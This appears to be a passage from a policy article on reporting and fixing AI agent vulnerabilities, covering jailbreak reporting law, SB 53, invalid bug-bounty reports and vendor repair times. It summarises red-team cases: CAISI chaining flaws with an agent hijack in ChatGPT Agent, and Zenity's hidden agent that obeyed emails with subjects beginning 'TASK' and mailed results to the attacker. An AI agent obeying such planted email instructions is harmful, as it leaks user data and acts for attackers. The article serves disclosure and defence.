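A user jailbreaking their own agent is a difficult case because the Act refers to the system owner's permission. If the agent runs entirely on the user's computer, the user owns the system and has given permission. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor could argue that it owns the system and that its terms forbid threats. On that reading, the vendor might have to report every jailbreak by a malicious user within 24 hours, including jailbreaks of chatbots. Lawmakers seem unlikely to have intended this, and a court would probably look for a breach of somebody's data or systems.

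California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is aimed at much larger harms. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, such as when someone is hurt because of a loss of control over a model. The stolen mailbox would not qualify, and neither would the threats or the forbidden text unless they led to something far worse.

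### Invalid reports and quick repairs

Vendors would also have more work because they would have to check invalid reports. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty program, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. According to Markovic, Google blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. Some flaws can still be reported to Google's other programs, and the company has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

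If 95 of every 100 reports are invalid and each takes an hour to check, staff spend 20 hours on checks for every valid report. The workload could be worse for jailbreak reports, because a language model can produce unlimited plausible prompts and some of them will work.

Reports about agents are, however, easier to check automatically than reports about a software library. The finder can submit the email used in the attack, the account settings and the action the agent should not take. An automated system can then run the attack 11 times and check whether the agent takes that action, so staff need to read only the reports that pass. This would remove most fabricated claims, but not rewordings of an attack the vendor already knows.

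There is also evidence that vendors can repair agents quickly. In 2025 a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI says that, under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI first thought other protections made the flaws useless, but it bypassed those protections by combining the two flaws with an agent hijack. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of the report.

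OpenAI doesn't describe the fix, but one business day is very little time to retrain and test a model. It probably corrected the conventional flaws, which would break the chain without making the model any harder to hijack. OpenAI also acted quickly in a second case. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Zenity found a way to plant an invisible agent that took orders from emails with subjects beginning "TASK" and mailed the results back to the attacker. Zenity reported the flaw on June 4, and OpenAI had fixed it by June 8. Microsoft took at least 56 days to address comparable attacks on Copilot.

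Repairs to safeguards have been slower. AISI worked with OpenAI from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, meeting about once a week and submitting more than a dozen detailed reports. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to enforce its policies better or train its classifiers further. At the end, universal jailbreaks were still possible but took sophisticated techniques to find. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes similar work at Anthropic, where the two governments' findings led the company to change the architecture of its safeguards as well as individual filters.

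The government testers had unusual advantages. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. OpenAI also let AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors and talk directly to the engineers. An ordinary finder reports a flaw through a web form, and a vendor that wanted to fix it within a day would first have to pick out that report from all the invalid ones.
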